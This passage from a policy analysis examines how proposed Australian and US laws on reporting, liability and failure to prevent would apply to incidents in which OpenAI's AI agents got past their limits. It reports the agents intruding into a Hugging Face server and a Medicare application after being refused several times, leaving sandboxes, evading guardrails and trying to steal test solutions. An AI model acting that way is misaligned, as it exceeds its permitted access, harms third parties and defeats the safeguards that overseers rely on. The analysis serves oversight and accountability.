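| AI Agent Accountability Act | No report or warning, but possible liability | The same, if the CFAA covers the Australian server |
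| Anthropic's draft | A report to the Department of Commerce if the intrusion counts as a major safety incident, date unknown | Probably nothing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A report to Homeland Security if the intrusion is on the list, date unknown, and preserved records | The same |
| OpenAI's call and California's recommendations | Depends on the law that follows | Depends on the law that follows |

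A fixed deadline might resemble those in existing Australian law, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours of becoming aware of them, and others within 72 hours. Applied to Medicare, the 12-hour limit would have expired by 13 August and the 72-hour limit by 15 August, but OpenAI's email arrived on 10 September.

The same limits would have expired by 21 and 23 July for the Hugging Face attack, but only if Australian law covered attacks on companies outside Australia. The wording of Recommendation 3 doesn't exclude such attacks. A government has good reason to want to know when a developer whose models its citizens use loses control of agents elsewhere. It would have less use for a detailed report on every foreign victim, so a bill could require a shorter one.

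Anthropic's draft is harder to apply because the result depends on how it defines a major safety incident. Baker Botts says the draft uses language from California's AI laws. If it borrows California's definition of a critical safety incident, the Hugging Face incident would again be borderline and the Medicare incident would almost certainly fall outside it. The 72-hour rule for evaluators would have made no difference, because OpenAI was running both sets of agents itself.

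The power to halt a model would probably not have mattered either. After July the Department of Commerce could have argued that OpenAI's research model posed a foreseeable risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack, but OpenAI was already shutting the model down by the time the department could have reached a judge.

The Kill Switch Act's rule on records could have been useful. The METR and Redwood researchers saw no activity from the agents' first message board. OpenAI cleared that board when it rebuilt its package server, although it says it kept the old storage. A duty to preserve records would make it unlawful to lose such evidence, but would not by itself give outside investigators access to it.

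### Why intent is hard to place

The CFAA makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face. One CFAA offence covers reckless damage, but only after an intentional intrusion, so a company that is merely careless with an agent does not commit it.

Prosecutors might argue that the agents were OpenAI's tools. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A company therefore can't disown its software as it might disown an employee who broke the rules. This helps attribute the intrusion to OpenAI, but prosecutors would still have to prove that someone intended it.

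They could also argue that OpenAI knew what its agents were likely to do and chose to ignore it. Their best evidence would be the on-call staff's advice in June that the ExploitGym run did not have to stop. But those staff had seen agents moving around OpenAI's own network, which is different from knowing that the agents would attack someone else's. A company that let a run continue after learning that its agents had entered an outside system would face much greater legal risk.

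A victim can bring a civil claim under the CFAA if it has lost at least $5,000. Hugging Face very probably spent more than that on forensic specialists alone, but it would still have to prove intentional access. The Act also bars civil claims over the negligent design of software. Hawley and Murphy's test for developers is close to one of negligent design, so their bill may have to change that provision before victims could rely on the test.

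An American non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has already sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. The group argues that OpenAI cannot escape responsibility by saying that an AI did it. Dickinson Wright notes that state computer crime laws also generally require intentional or knowing conduct.

Australian law has the same difficulty. The federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised. According to cash.ch, the Medicare application denied the agent access several times before the agent found a way in. Those refusals would be strong evidence that a human intruder knew the access was unauthorised, but OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion only in August. Arab48, citing the Associated Press, reports that it is unclear whether the access broke Australian law. Nobody has tested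 the question in court, and Australian police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Hawley and Murphy would shift the question from the intrusion to the decision to run or build the agent. In MeriTalk's summary of the rule for operators, the agent causes damage "recklessly", but a court cannot examine a program's state of mind as it would a person's. Hawley is clearer in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, where he describes users who deploy agents in a reckless way, so the court would examine the user's conduct.

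For developers, the words "had reason to know" matter most. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models might hack when it was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking. In the Medicare case, the assigned task was to find public statistics, so OpenAI could say that it did not expect hacking. But a prosecutor would say that OpenAI had reason to know, because agents had reached the internet without permission on 26 May, more than three weeks before the Medicare intrusion, and an internal team had noticed.

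Krishnan says Hawley is seeking strict liability, which normally makes a defendant liable even if it took every precaution. The announced bill is milder because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable.

Contracts may weaken its effect on developers. Dickinson Wright warns that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A contract can determine whether the provider or its customer ultimately pays a victim's civil claim, but it cannot transfer a criminal charge.

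### A "failure to prevent" offence

Recommendation 8 of the Australian review suggests a way to avoid the problem of intent. It asks officials to consider an offence that would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company responsible for developing it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The trial would be about the company's precautions, such as how it isolated the model, what it monitored and how it responded to earlier warnings. A prosecutor would not need to show that anyone meant to break in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said companies should not be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

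Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if someone associated with it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. That offence depends on a human committing a crime, which an AI agent cannot do, so the new law would need its own definition of harmful conduct. Covering every unauthorised login would catch trivial cases, but requiring serious damage might exclude the Medicare intrusion, whose direct implications Albanese called minor. Bot Mutiny reports that he did not directly answer when journalists asked whether the proposed laws would have covered the intrusion.

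The burden of proof may also differ. The bribery law requires the company to prove that its procedures were adequate, whereas the wording quoted from the review makes the lack of reasonable steps part of the offence, so the prosecution would normally have to prove it. Prosecutors would then depend on alert records, internal messages and test settings that the developer holds.

On the published facts, they would have a serious case over Hugging Face. OpenAI restarted the tests with the same model and the same impossible tasks two days after finding that agents had compromised a server. OpenAI could reply that it had repaired the server before restarting, and that the agents later used other flaws nobody knew about. The Medicare case looks weaker on harm but no weaker on precautions, because OpenAI gave an experimental model live internet access without the full safeguards of its products and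 took up to 54 days to find the intrusion.

A court would have to decide what was reasonable in June 2026, when no law had set a standard. It would probably look at what other developers did and at the company's own published rules. This could discourage companies from publishing ambitious rules, since breaking them would help the prosecution. The planned regulator could reduce that problem by setting minimum precautions for everyone.

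The offence as quoted covers only the company responsible for developing the model. If an evaluator repeated Irregular's mistake, the developer might face a charge, but the evaluator would not. That would give developers a strong reason to check an evaluator's network before a test.

Critics object to blaming the maker at all. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares Hawley's plan to making car manufacturers pay when a robber uses one of their cars to get away. The objection is fair when a criminal directs an agent to attack somebody, but in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases no criminal directed the agent, and the maker was running it. RedState also argues that heavy liability would slow American companies in their competition with China. It might, but the reasonable-safeguards test requires only the precautions that a court would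 expect of a careful company.

Fines may be too small to change how the largest developers behave. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Guardian that these companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and called for their leaders to be criminally liable. Murphy says the American bill would threaten the heads of large AI companies with prison. Personal liability would give leaders a strong reason to act, but it could fall on the wrong person, since OpenAI says Sam Altman did not know about the Medicare intrusion when he met Australia's deputy prime minister.

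### Near misses and the flood of reports

A duty to report every near miss could overwhelm a regulator with reports and take engineers away from repairs. According to geomastery's *a harder target*, Australia's Home Affairs department admits in a review that compliance reporting draws scarce cybersecurity staff away from responding to incidents.

The number of reports a law would produce depends mostly on what triggers the duty to report. Florida's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, alleges that by late September developers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their products had evaded guardrails, left sandboxes or done something similar. OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties", according to Dickinson Wright. The allegation is unproven and covers several companies, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, judging by these figures, a trigger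 based on "misaligned behaviour" could produce hundreds of times as many reports as one based on confirmed entry into someone else's system.

Near misses are still worth reporting, because they show which barriers are weak before anyone gets hurt. Reports of OpenAI's troubles in May and June would have been valuable to other developers. American aviation handles the volume of reports by keeping near misses separate from accidents. NASA's confidential system receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers and others, and analysts look for patterns in them. An AI law could likewise require a prompt report of each confirmed breach and a quarterly summary of near misses, grouped by cause. Developers would still have to investigate the near misses, which they should be doing anyway.

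### Short deadlines and mistaken first reports

A company that reports within three days will get some things wrong. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents had been trying to steal a test's solutions, but the outside researchers later found a different main motive. Under a law with heavy penalties, a mistake like that could look like a false statement to the authorities, so lawyers would remove everything uncertain from the first report.

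The July statement was useful despite the mistake, because it prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Waiting does not guarantee accuracy either, as the Medicare email showed. A short deadline works better if the law requires little information at first, followed by updates, and punishes only those who knowingly mislead or fail to correct an error. The accounts of the Australian and American proposals do not mention such a rule.

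"Immediately" is also a poor deadline because a strict regulator could apply it to the first unconfirmed alarm, while a relaxed one could accept a week. With a limit of 72 hours from confirmation, both the company and the regulator would know when the deadline had passed.

### Whether liability deters candour

Hawley expects developers to take more care if they have to pay for what their agents do. But under his bill, a test showing that a model can hack would be evidence that the developer knew about the danger, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to run fewer tests and keep fewer transcripts.

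The bill partly addresses this with the phrase "had reason to know", because a developer could not protect itself simply by avoiding the tests. Candour can also help a defendant. OpenAI is fighting the California lawsuit partly by pointing to the technical report it published and its decision to slow development. Under any law that requires a company to take reasonable steps, a detailed record of those steps is the natural defence. Such records help much less if they show that the company ignored warnings, and a company in that position has the most to hide.

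Lawmakers can encourage disclosure by treating organisations that report a breach promptly better than those that conceal one. Independent Australia argues that organisations will hide near misses if disclosure brings only punishment. It proposes giving credit to those that report and fix problems quickly, and imposing stronger consequences on those that suppress evidence. NASA's aviation reporting system works in a similar way. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the event involved a crime or an accident.

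Australia's Limited Use rules would need adjusting for AI. They generally prevent regulators from using information a company shares against it in civil enforcement, but authorities may still use it to investigate a crime. If Parliament created a failure-to-prevent offence and copied the rules unchanged, a company's prompt report could start a criminal investigation of that company. Parliament could make a prompt and honest report count as evidence that the company took reasonable steps, or as a reason for a lighter sentence. Full immunity would go too far, because a developer could ignore every warning and still avoid prosecution by reporting the breach on time.

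### Whether reports help attackers

A government office that collects reports of AI breaches will hold descriptions of security flaws, some of them not yet fixed, and the office could itself be breached. In January 2024, intruders got into a CISA system that held security information about American chemical plants.

An initial report can leave out the details an attacker would want. The regulator needs to know which model was involved, whose system it entered, when it did so and whether it has stopped. The developer can supply the technical method later through a secure channel if investigators need it. The same caution applies to the records in the Kill Switch Act. Developers can preserve model weights on their own isolated machines, since a central government copy would be an attractive target for theft.

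Failing to report a flaw also gives attackers more time to use it. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in the Medicare server on 15 September, 88 days after the agent used it, and anyone else who found it in that period could have used it too. A prompt report, passed straight to the agency, would have shortened that period by about a month.

### One national rule or many

A developer with a serious breach in 2027 may have to report it to California, New York and Illinois, each with its own form and deadline, and possibly to the EU and Australia. In the first days of a breach, the staff filling in those forms may also be trying to stop it. Anthropic's draft would simplify reporting within the United States by overriding some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

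How much would be lost depends on what replaces those laws. A national rule with a definition as narrow as California's would leave most of the 2026 breaches unreported and stop states from adopting a wider one. California appears to want to do more, since Varona describes its November recommendations as an attempt to close a gap in federal oversight. Hawley and Murphy would give state attorneys general a larger role, whereas under Anthropic's draft only the Department of Commerce could ask a court to halt a model.

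Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it would have to obey the law it drafted. Hawley has said "no" to letting AI companies write the regulations, and lawmakers are right to be suspicious of the parts of the draft that limit the government's powers. That is a reason to change those parts, but it doesn't make several slightly different forms for the same event any more useful.

Congress could set a national minimum for reporting, with one form and one recipient that passes each report to the states concerned, and let states require more. This would spare developers most of the duplication, but it would not give them the single set of rules they want, because a state could still demand reports of near misses or impose larger fines.

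None of the federal bills will be easy to pass. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. RedState doubts that any such proposal will pass this late in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. The Illinois and New York reporting duties are due to begin that same week, so if the override in Anthropic's draft becomes law, it will probably displace state rules already in effect.
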